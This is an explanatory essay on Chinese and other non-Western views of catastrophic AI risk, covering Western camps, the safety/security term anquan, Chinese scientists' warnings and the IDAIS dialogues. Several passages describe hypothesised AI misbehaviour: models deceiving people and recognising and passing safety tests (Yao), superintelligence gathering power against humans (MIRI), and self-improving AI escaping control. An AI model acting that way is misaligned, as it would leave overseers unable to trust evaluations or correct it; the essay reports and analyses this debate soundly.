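# Chinese and other non-Western positions on catastrophic AI risk

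## The US and British camps on AI risk, and the terms used in China

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of mass death or lasting damage to whole societies. Existential risk is the part of it that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. In the 1960s, before there was an AI industry, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines repeatedly improve their own design until they surpass human ability. Governments took up the issue much later. Britain held the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and announced there a state institute to evaluate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day.

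Most English-language accounts describe the debate over AI risk in terms of groups that formed in the United States and Britain. Chinese scientists, officials and companies also argue about AI, as do people in the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. English-speaking readers often encounter these arguments in translation and under American and British labels, and both the translations and the labels can mislead.

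### Four camps

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the debate into three narratives, those of existential-risk proponents, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, based on one manifesto-like text from each group. The sample is small, and Oldenburg and Papyshev call the result a snapshot, but manifestos are blunt, so the differences are clear. The scheme should also include a fourth view, that AI is a normal technology.

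Existential-risk proponents mainly ask whether people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Oldenburg and Papyshev chose *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, as their text for this camp. *The Problem* argues that companies try to build systems that pursue goals because such systems are useful. Once such a system becomes a superintelligence, far better than people at most mental work, it will probably have goals that differ from ours and will gather power and resources to reach them. People would then be obstacles, or not worth the resources needed to keep them alive. MIRI wants governments to agree on an "off switch", an international ability to halt development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related case in *Superintelligence* (2014), which he wrote at Oxford. MIRI is at the strict end of this camp. Others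 who share its fear work inside AI companies, trying to make systems reliably follow human intentions.

Accelerationists ask what is holding progress back. Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, wrote their best-known text, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He holds that everything good comes from growth, and that technology is its only unlimited source, since population and natural resources eventually run up against limits. He therefore argues that delay also harms people, because a better medicine or machine would have saved some of them. He wants regulators to step aside and markets to decide what gets built. Oldenburg and Papyshev see a more nationalist version in the Trump administration's 2025 order on American leadership in AI, which treats development as a race between states.

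Critical scholars focus on the people AI already harms and ask who has the power to stop that harm. They stress surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of workers. The third text is the research philosophy statement of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. DAIR's researchers want affected communities to help frame the research and be paid for it, and they defend the right to refuse a harmful system even when engineers could build it. In this camp's view, talk of a future machine takeover draws attention away from companies and agencies that are doing damage today.

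Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave the fourth camp its name with their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They focus on how quickly organisations absorb an invention. Electricity took decades to reshape factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and most slowly where mistakes kill people, which would leave time to build controls. They accept that AI may change society as much as electricity did. They want policy to build resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb accidents and misuse, and they oppose keeping powerful models in a few hands because they think it concentrates power dangerously.

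Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that each of their three narratives treats the future as fixed unless its own remedy arrives in time. This fits MIRI well and Andreessen fairly well, but it fits DAIR badly, since the right to refuse a technology only makes sense if that technology's future is open.

### What a camp is

A camp is a group whose answers to several separate questions tend to go together, although the answers do not logically depend on each other. Someone can believe that AI may escape control and still want every model to be public, or think extinction talk is a distraction and still want a slowdown. Six questions separate these views, and they can be put to a regulator in Beijing or a scholar in Nairobi as easily as to anyone in Berkeley. One of them concerns open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

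| Question | Existential-risk proponents | Accelerationists | Critical scholars | AI as normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI escape human control? | Yes, and by default it will | No, or the fear is a pretext for regulation | The wrong question; people and firms are responsible | Not suddenly; control is ordinary engineering and oversight |
| How likely is catastrophe, and how soon? | Likely without intervention, perhaps soon | Negligible; stagnation is the danger | Serious harm is already here | Large changes take decades |
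| Should development slow? | Yes, or stop | No, it should speed up | Harmful systems should not be built | No general slowdown |
| Who should govern? | States together, by treaty | Markets | Affected communities | Existing institutions, sector by sector |
| Are weights better open? | Mostly no, for the strongest models | Yes | Divided | Mostly yes |
| Does talk of extinction distract from other harms? | No | It distracts from growth | Yes | Yes, and it can produce bad policy |

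These are typical answers, and individuals' views vary. The row on weights is the roughest generalization. Oldenburg and Papyshev did not ask about weights, and critical scholars disagree about them because public weights let outsiders inspect a model but also let anyone misuse it.

The first two questions can have different answers. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, published a report on AI risk. According to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing group Concordia AI, CAICT's analysts accepted that loss of control over human-level AI would be extremely severe, but gave it medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely in the near term. They therefore answered yes to the first question and "not yet" to the second. Oldenburg and Papyshev, who give China one paragraph, place its policy within national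 development planning and entirely outside the existential-risk frame. How well the four bundles hold together outside the United States and Britain therefore needs to be tested.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese technical writing uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, illustrates this with the UK's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to stress national security and criminal misuse. English speakers see a change of policy in the new name, but the usual Chinese translation uses the same word in both names.

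Zhao, an engineer at Wuhan University, distinguishes safety from security with a quick test borrowed from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm the surroundings do to the system. A self-driving car that fails to recognise an obstacle has a safety problem. If an attacker installs a false software update that alters what the car's sensors register, the car has a security problem that becomes a safety problem on the road. Zhao worries that a Chinese review panel that hears only of an *anquan* problem may check the list of hazards and never ask who might attack. Zhao therefore proposes a second word, *anbao* (安保), for security, but concedes that habit is the strongest objection, since *anquan* is already in the titles of China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law.

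Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for *anquan*, and their choice affects how readers understand the text. A 2024 Chinese technical document on generative AI came with its own English title, which used "security". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, using "safety" in most places because its translators judged that the document mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate sabotage. The Chinese title of a follow-up standard contains *anquan* twice, and CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* translates it first as "cybersecurity" and then as "safety". DigiChina's *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019) uses "security",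 so its "security issues" include Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which few English speakers would consider a security topic. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, kept both words in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese AI policy texts, ranks *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", first among the central terms in the Chinese documents. It ranks above "artificial intelligence", although it occurs only 196 times against 371. The table translates *anquan* as "safety", even though the study is about how governments turn AI into a security matter. The count does not show that Chinese policy is a programme of AI safety in the Berkeley sense, as a reader could conclude from that translation, or a programme of national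 defence, as a reader could conclude from "security".

Even specialists at the same event can understand "safety" differently. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where President Xi Jinping spoke about keeping AI safe. A leading AI safety researcher joked on the sidelines that Xi's remarks "could have been written by me", but Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that the working definition of "safety" there was security and information control.

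### Loss of control, misuse and content control

In a document about AI, *anquan* can refer to three different worries. Two of them are loss of control and misuse. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct, which can happen without anyone intending harm. Misuse means the system does what its user asks, and the user wants a weapon, a fraud or a cyberattack. In 2025, CAICT tested 15 open-source coding models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai for this kind of risk. In one set of tests, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

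China's most developed AI rules concern content control, the state's power to decide what a system may tell its users. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, examined the standards that Chinese regulators released in 2025 under the heading of AI safety. They list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values", including undermining national unity, at the top. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. Colville then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu (now Z.ai) and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's offered some suggestions along with official ones. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training* concerns another draft standard, in which one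 definition covers both people's physical safety and the censorship of criticism of Communist Party rule.

Zhao's engineering test does not help much with this, because a Chinese regulator sees a chatbot that prints criticism of the Party as a system harming its surroundings. "Safety" is therefore a correct translation, but an English reader will still misunderstand it.

Observers disagree about how far the Chinese and Western meanings have converged. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that China cared about the same safety risks. Colville thinks this mistakes shared words for shared aims. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find real movement toward the Western meaning in a government-backed but non-binding framework of September 2025, whose drafters discuss weapons knowledge and human control over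 AI as risks in their own right. They also say that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding rules. Loss of control has therefore entered the advisory documents, while most of the law concerns content. The remedy a speaker proposes can help show which meaning they intend. Circuit breakers and a final human decision address loss of control, removing weapons data from training material addresses misuse, and a bank of 2,000 questions about politics addresses speech. Colville points out that these categories can overlap, since some Western safety researchers count AI-assisted control of public opinion by authoritarian governments as a catastrophic risk in itself.

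### Who speaks in China, and with what authority

Academicians are members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences or the Chinese Academy of Engineering, the highest academic title a scientist in China can hold. They cannot issue rules, but they have prestige and sometimes access to leaders. Zheng Nanning, an academician in engineering, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body of about two dozen people, in April 2025. That July, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*, he warned of losing control of AI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws mostly on talks and articles in Chinese for domestic audiences, and counts such experts among the most authoritative voices an interested layperson in China will hear. But Geopolitechs' *China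 Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a government that had grown cautious about new rules by 2025, while academics kept debating them, apparently with little effect.

Chinese ministries and regulators can compel companies to comply. The most important for AI is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. Companies must file their models with it before a public launch. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is responsible for the industry, and the Ministry of Public Security runs the police. TC260 is a national standards committee directed by the CAC. Its framework documents are not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials would. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial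 Intelligence* cautions that the stricter measures in a finished standard may be hard to enforce while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

State-affiliated think tanks do advisory, testing and drafting work. CAICT works under the industry ministry and plays a central role in standards, safety evaluations and corporate pledges, so its reports are good evidence of what officials are reading but weaker evidence of what leaders have decided. In November 2025 an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, published a report on AI risks to "even human survival". AI Safety in China noted that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Government-backed laboratories are in a similar position, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies that do the work of a national AI safety institute, includes two: the Shanghai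 AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

Companies decide what to build, how much to test it and whether to publish the weights. They also help write the rules. Baidu, Zhipu and the cloud arms of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the 2024 document that CSET translated, alongside universities and a police research institute. Graylin and colleagues found that the leading laboratories generally treated safety as a compliance duty. Similarly, Matt Sheehan argued in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* in 2026 that heavy obligations to the state leave Chinese developers less inclined to add the voluntary tests for extreme risks that American developers run.

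One person can belong to several of these groups. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and, since 2026, has also chaired TC260's working group on AI safety. The working group's vice-chairs include people from CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, according to AI Safety in China. China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Zhou's laboratory, published a commentary on the CAC's website saying that the TC260 framework should guard national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. The commentary is not policy, but it carries more weight than a private opinion because the regulator chose to publish it.

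## Chinese scientists: warnings of lost control, and the case for development first

In 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, wrote an article on whether people could build a "superbrain", a machine that matches or surpasses the human brain. He saw no fundamental obstacle and thought engineers could copy the brain, physically or in simulation. According to Logogram, he expected that machines could have parts that outperform neurons, run without stopping, cooperate in any number and improve their own design. Huang thought the world would know by 2025 whether machines could overtake people. He was hopeful about the result, although he wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He expected a superbrain to be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than people and to help them go beyond the limits of their bodies.

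Few Chinese researchers wrote about such machines in the next few years. Logogram counts a 2021 paper by Huang and six colleagues among the earliest substantial Chinese discussions of AGI, AI that matches humans across most mental work. Huang and his co-authors named three sources of danger: people cannot see how a model reaches its answers, algorithms and hardware fail, and a system might develop a "consciousness" that nobody can control. They proposed studying the systems better, aligning them with human values, and standardising their design and training. Western researchers had drawn up similar lists. The details are muddled, though. In one passage Huang and his colleagues want AGI to acquire something like human consciousness, and in another they say consciousness lets it evade control. They recommend evolutionary algorithms, which vary and select rules over many rounds, as a feasible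 way to instil human values, but a paragraph later they call this extremely difficult and conclude that only a copy of a whole human brain would work.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who helped set up its AI research group in 1978, worried about a more immediate loss of control. He divides the history of AI into three generations. The first followed rules that programmers wrote by hand, which made it rigid. The second learns from data and can do far more, but it breaks easily when conditions change, and its makers can neither fully explain nor fully control it. Zhang wants a third generation that combines knowledge with data. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only once the machines approached human intelligence. Instead, he said, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary".

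Zhang's argument does not depend on superintelligence, which makes it harder to dismiss as science fiction. In 2022 he was thinking mainly of biased algorithms and fraud using faked video, and he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. He wanted laws and public pressure against deliberate misuse. For accidents, he recommended rigorous evaluation, supervision from research to use, and remedies prepared in advance.

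Zhang has also warned that if machines become more intelligent than people, we will lose control of them, and has said that governments should restrict such machines. Logogram quotes him on "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops "subjective consciousness", by which he probably means lasting goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan. He also thinks that an intelligent machine needs some freedom and initiative, and so cannot obey people completely. If he is right, progress in AI means giving up some control, yet his proposals are mostly about testing, supervision and international standards rather than slowing progress. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the problem.

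### The letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published the first prominent proposal for a slowdown, an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. Within weeks, Chinese experts were divided over it. Huang signed the letter, as did Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Several other experts in mainland China and Hong Kong supported it and warned that development was "too fast", according to the South China Morning Post's *Several Chinese AI experts back call by Musk and others*. Some practitioners complained that the letter spread fear about AI.

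Huang has not withdrawn his support for the letter, but he now describes the remedy differently. In a mid-2025 interview he claimed that the letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which Logogram calls implausible because OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime. In the same interview he said that people should build stronger shields rather than dull a spear for fear that it is too sharp. Better defences help against a criminal with a powerful model, even while models improve. But if the model itself is the danger, the defences have to stop something that may be cleverer than the people who built them. Huang himself listed reasons in 2015 why it would be cleverer.

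Huang also distinguishes sudden dangers, which frighten people into action as the first atomic bomb did, from slow ones such as pollution from chemical fertilisers. He counts the flood of low-quality machine-written text as a slow danger. He expects AGI around 2045. He has called for society to invest as much in managing the risks as in development, but doubts that it will. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the state-backed laboratory he chairs, has itself produced little safety research.

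Zeng Yi has argued more directly than any of the others for slowing down. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, signed it too. In July Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. He said people had not given a superintelligence "any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding such reasons might take decades.

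Zeng expanded on the argument in an interview in March 2024. A mind far beyond ours "will see humans as humans see ants", and it may compete with us for resources. It could harm us without hating us, just as people who build a road over an anthill have nothing against the ants. On a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng said that there was no scientific evidence or practical method for keeping a superintelligence from causing a catastrophe. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to build one, and a person can accept that without thinking disaster likely.

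MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects most of these remarks. MIRI makes a very similar case for an international halt, and it selected statements suggesting that China would cooperate, so the memo is a poor guide to how many Chinese scientists agree with Zeng. But Zeng does reach Chinese readers through official media. In February 2026 he discussed superintelligence with Peng Fei, a commentator for the Party's newspaper, People's Daily. China Daily published English excerpts as *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", with a note that the views were not necessarily its own.

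### Deception, self-improvement and the 45-degree rule

Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, won the Turing Award, the field's highest prize, in 2000 and later returned to China from the United States. In June 2025 he warned of "existential risks" from AI and said, "Once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people."

A model's deceit could lead to catastrophe by making safety tests unreliable. Developers judge whether a model is safe by asking it questions and watching what it does, and they correct what they dislike. They assume that the model will behave afterwards as it does in a test. If a model can recognise a test and has some reason to pass it, good results are no longer evidence that it is safe, but they still make developers more confident. Yao's warning is therefore also a problem for rigorous evaluation, Zhang Bo's main remedy for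 accidents. A month later Yao signed a joint statement by Chinese and foreign scientists which said that evidence of this behaviour was increasing.

After the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Yao said that nobody could predict how AI would change society, but that people everywhere could live better as long as governments handled safety well, according to Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*. He thought Shanghai could become one of the world's main centres for that work.

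Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who had briefed the Politburo that April, spoke at the same conference about the move from "model-driven" to "intent-driven" AI, meaning systems that understand a goal, plan how to reach it and work with other AI systems. He argued that such systems already show some capacity to improve themselves. Once AI is in charge of its own training, he said, it will develop faster because people no longer set the pace, and it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He added that a company or country that rushes AI into use may gain a temporary advantage, but will probably end up with systems that people understand and supervise less.

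This is close to I. J. Good's argument from the 1960s, with the race between states added. AI Safety in China considered the speech notable because Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier AI safety before. But the argument was one slide of a longer talk, and it shows what he thought in July, not necessarily what he told the Politburo in April.

Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. He worked for IBM in the United States for over a decade and then ran AI at the online retailer JD.com. His "AI-45° Law" holds that safety and capability should advance together, following a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. He says too much work goes into capability, so the real line is too flat. Logogram suspects that he took the idea from a similar graph by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models.

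The rule is hard to apply because nobody has comparable units for safety and capability. Taken literally, it would also require a laboratory to hold back a stronger model until safety caught up. Zhou has put more effort into the alternative, speeding up safety work. He and his colleagues arranged safety methods on a "ladder". On the lowest rung, engineers train a model on examples of good behaviour. On the middle rung, they can inspect and correct it while it works. On the top rung, the model examines its own reasoning and keeps revising its understanding of what people value. Logogram questions this arrangement because very similar training methods sit on different rungs and some entries are research goals that nobody has reached. Zhou also grades AI from L1 to L5, and he wants systems at L4, which would surpass 99% of experts in many fields, to have this ability to reflect. If Yao is right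 about deception, those systems' accounts of their own values deserve the least trust.

Still, the Shanghai laboratory does more of this work than almost any other in China. In 2025 it published a risk framework, written with Concordia AI, that sets red lines for capabilities such as self-replication, strategic deception and AI research without human control, along with misuse risks such as biological weapons. Its researchers then tested 18 leading models against these red lines. Zhou describes his aim as moving from making AI safe to making safe AI, which means building safety in from the start. But Logogram could not find a fundamental difference between the training of SafeWork-R1, the laboratory's main example, and the usual methods for large models.

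### The case for development first

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published essays saying their companies had slowed their own work. Faisal (2026) reports in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* that Amodei had postponed training Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, partly to fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before deploying new capabilities, and he wanted a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

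A panel in Hong Kong replied two days later. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "simply because of one concern or another". He wanted regulators to focus on making systems trustworthy and to limit only those that could exceed their original design or change their own goals.

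The South China Morning Post reported this on 3 December, and other outlets repeated it, some with a different emphasis. The Russian site sia.ru, which relays the news agency TASS, presents Gao as answering the fear that humanity will lose control of AI. But its quotes from him do not mention loss of control, and his one exception covers that case. He does not deny the danger, but he rejects it as a reason to slow everything else.

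Gao's reported remarks are brief, but the case behind them is serious. Anybody can imagine a way in which a new technology might go wrong. If that were enough to stop work, nobody would build anything, and Andreessen's complaint about the harm of delay would apply every time. Limits should therefore apply to the feature that makes a system dangerous. Zeng and Yao fear a system that pursues goals its makers did not give it, and Gao's rule would restrict that system without restricting weather models and factory robots. A general slowdown would delay all of them, and a country that relies on AI for growth, as China plans to, would lose some of that growth even if the feared system never arrived.

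Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, argued on the same panel that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and new designs coexist, and called for companies to be legally required to report incidents. He also said that AI is a system that engineers build, not a natural force beyond control. This is a fair reply to Zeng's ant analogy, since ants had no part in designing the people who ignore them. The best Chinese answer to Gong's point is Zhang Bo's 2022 complaint that engineers had already built systems they could not control.

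The comparison with aviation only partly supports Gong. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it, which looks rather like Amodei's waiting period. Aviation also became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and the industry changed its designs. Mandatory reporting would let AI companies learn from accidents in the same way, but not from the kind Zeng worries about, which would leave nobody alive to investigate.

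Other Chinese commentators go further and attack the motives of those who want a slowdown. When Amodei first called for one in September 2026, the state newspaper Global Times interviewed Chinese technology analysts and concluded that American companies wanted to protect their market dominance. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) points out that the same companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. A second article, Qi's *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (2026), cites experts who thought that the Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. A pause does benefit whoever is ahead, but people with a selfish reason to warn of a danger may still be right about it. By November, Amodei and Altman had both slowed some of their work, at what Altman called "a real competitive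 cost".

Other sceptics doubt that the present technology will develop as widely predicted. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, told a forum at Peking University in January 2025 that the race was above all a struggle to control the narrative, according to CSET's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That spring he warned of "chaotic investment" and urged China to look for breakthroughs in theory and philosophy instead of following Western paths, according to Cai's *'Giving machines a heart'* (2025). The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* cites Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University, among those alarmed by the hype around large language models.

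If Zhu and Mei are right, the fear and the race are both premature. But neither says in the statements cited here that a superintelligence would be safe, and Zhu's institute is trying to build general AI by another route. Their doubts also date from 2025. By December 2026 the Hong Kong panel, which opposed a slowdown, reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, which makes it harder to argue that the whole subject is hype.

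### What they share and where they part

Gao and Zeng agree that people must stay in control of AI, and Gao would use the law to ensure it in the extreme case. Both camps also want more technical work on safety. At a forum in Shanghai in late 2026, He Jifeng, an academician and professor emeritus at East China Normal University, said that AI should never become a "black box". He wanted engineers to be able to explain, verify and trace what a system does, and to use formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification. Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the safety company Fangcun AI, argued that repairing faults after a product is finished no longer works, because new faults appear as models improve and some models can already carry out attacks by themselves. Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt* (2026), which reports both men's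 remarks, presents trustworthiness as a way to win the global competition in AI, so even an official who cares only about development can support this research.

Both sides also want to work with the United States. Gao said that cooperation would speed up progress and that conflict would hurt both countries. Gong wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report to the other.

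Chinese scientists disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Zeng told the Security Council that the risk of extinction exists in both the short and long term, while Gao spoke of "one concern or another", as if it were one of many. Their timelines also differ, but these do not predict who wants a slowdown. Huang does not expect AGI until around 2045, yet signed the pause letter. Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and chaired the Hong Kong panel, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. He still emphasized how models behave rather than slowing their development.

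The disagreement is probably about whether anyone can recognise a dangerous system in time. Gao's rule works if a regulator can tell beforehand which systems might exceed their design or rewrite their goals. Xue warned on the same panel that even leading developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. Yao's deceptive model would be harder still to recognise, because it would look harmless in tests. Gao could reply that a general slowdown does not identify the dangerous system either, and that better tests come from continued work. Zeng could answer that a slowdown would at least give researchers time to invent those tests. Which of them is right depends on whether safety research needs the newest models to make progress, and neither side has offered much evidence on that in these exchanges.

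If AI systems already help to design their successors, Gao's exception may cover some of the world's most advanced research. Gao and Amodei would then disagree less than it seems from the headlines, since Amodei's speed limit applies specifically to recursive self-improvement.

### Who advises the state

The seven scientists discussed most here all have some connection with the Chinese state, but some of these connections are much more significant than others.

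| Scientist | On limiting development | Connection with the state |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Slow down until someone can show superintelligence is safe | Helps lead the China AI Safety and Development Association |
| Andrew Yao | Urgent global governance | Helps lead the same association; met a Politburo member in July 2025 |
| Zheng Nanning | Warns against hasty deployment | Briefed the Politburo in April 2025 |
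| Zhou Bowen | Safety must keep pace with capability | Runs a state-backed laboratory; chairs a national working group on AI safety standards |
| Huang Tiejun | Signed the pause letter; now prefers stronger defences | Chairs a state-backed laboratory |
| Zhang Bo | Restrict machines that surpass people | Formerly on an expert group for the state's "863" technology programme |
| Gao Wen | Only on systems that exceed their design or change their goals | Sits on the national strategic advisory committee on AI |

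The China AI Safety and Development Association is the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Yao and the British-Canadian computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai. According to the official account, Chen spoke of "coordinating development with safety", but it is unclear from this whether Yao or Hinton changed Chen's mind.

Zheng gave a single briefing, whereas Gao has a standing role on the advisory committee and also lectured the Politburo on AI in October 2018. Gao's access therefore weakens the case for treating Zheng's as a sign that China's leaders fear a loss of control. Zhou perhaps has the most practical influence, because his working group helps write the standards that companies follow. In July 2025, Huo Fupeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, praised the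 45-degree rule as a leading Chinese example of thinking about frontier safety.

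## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Some of these scientists have also signed warnings with Western colleagues through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Chinese and Western researchers have met five times in this series since October 2023, and participants have signed a joint statement on extreme risks from AI after each meeting. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University founded the series with Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who has also won the Turing Award, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

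### Who meets, and in what capacity

The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the meetings. It began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and has since become independent, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Some of the money comes from American philanthropy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists grants of $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the dialogues. In 2025 the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted the meetings.

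Participants attend as individuals. *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organisers published by the American think tank IAPS, likens such events to "track II" diplomacy, in which people who do not officially represent their governments discuss matters between states. Most participants have a technical background in AI, but some have close ties to government. Fu Ying, who signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements, is a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Ong Chen Hui signed the Venice statement while serving as an official at Singapore's media and technology regulator.

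The usual argument for relying on scientists draws on the Cold War. Gardels (2024), in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where Eastern and Western scientists began discussing nuclear weapons in 1957. He credits Pugwash with influencing several arms-control treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He argues that money and national security have put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside can push back.

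Gardels advises the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the Venice meeting, so he is not a neutral judge. "Disinterested" is also too generous, since the signatories include Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, and staff from ByteDance, Stepfun and Anthropic. But a rule for AI companies is more likely to work if some of the people who would have to follow it helped write it.

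IDAIS publishes the names for its first four meetings. For the fifth, Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders.

| Meeting | Signatories from Chinese institutions include | Signatories from elsewhere include |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 18–20 October 2023 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Zhang Hongjiang (Beijing Academy of AI) | Bengio, Russell, Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) |
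| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance) | Bengio, Russell, Geoffrey Hinton, Toby Ord (Oxford) |
| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | Yao, Zeng Yi, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Tang Jie (Zhipu) | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Sam Bowman (Anthropic), Mary Robinson (former president of Ireland) |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Wei Kai (CAICT), Zhu Yibo (Stepfun) | Bengio, Russell, Hinton, Bowman, Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety) |
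| London, 17–19 April 2026 | Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang | Bengio, Russell |

### Ditchley Park and Beijing: the red lines

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, according to both Tsinghua AIR, the institute Zhang led, and *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a press release from CHAI, Russell's research centre. Gardels mistakenly places it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI Safety Summit two weeks later. More than 20 people attended the meeting and 19 signed its statement, which the organisers released on 31 October, just before the government summit.

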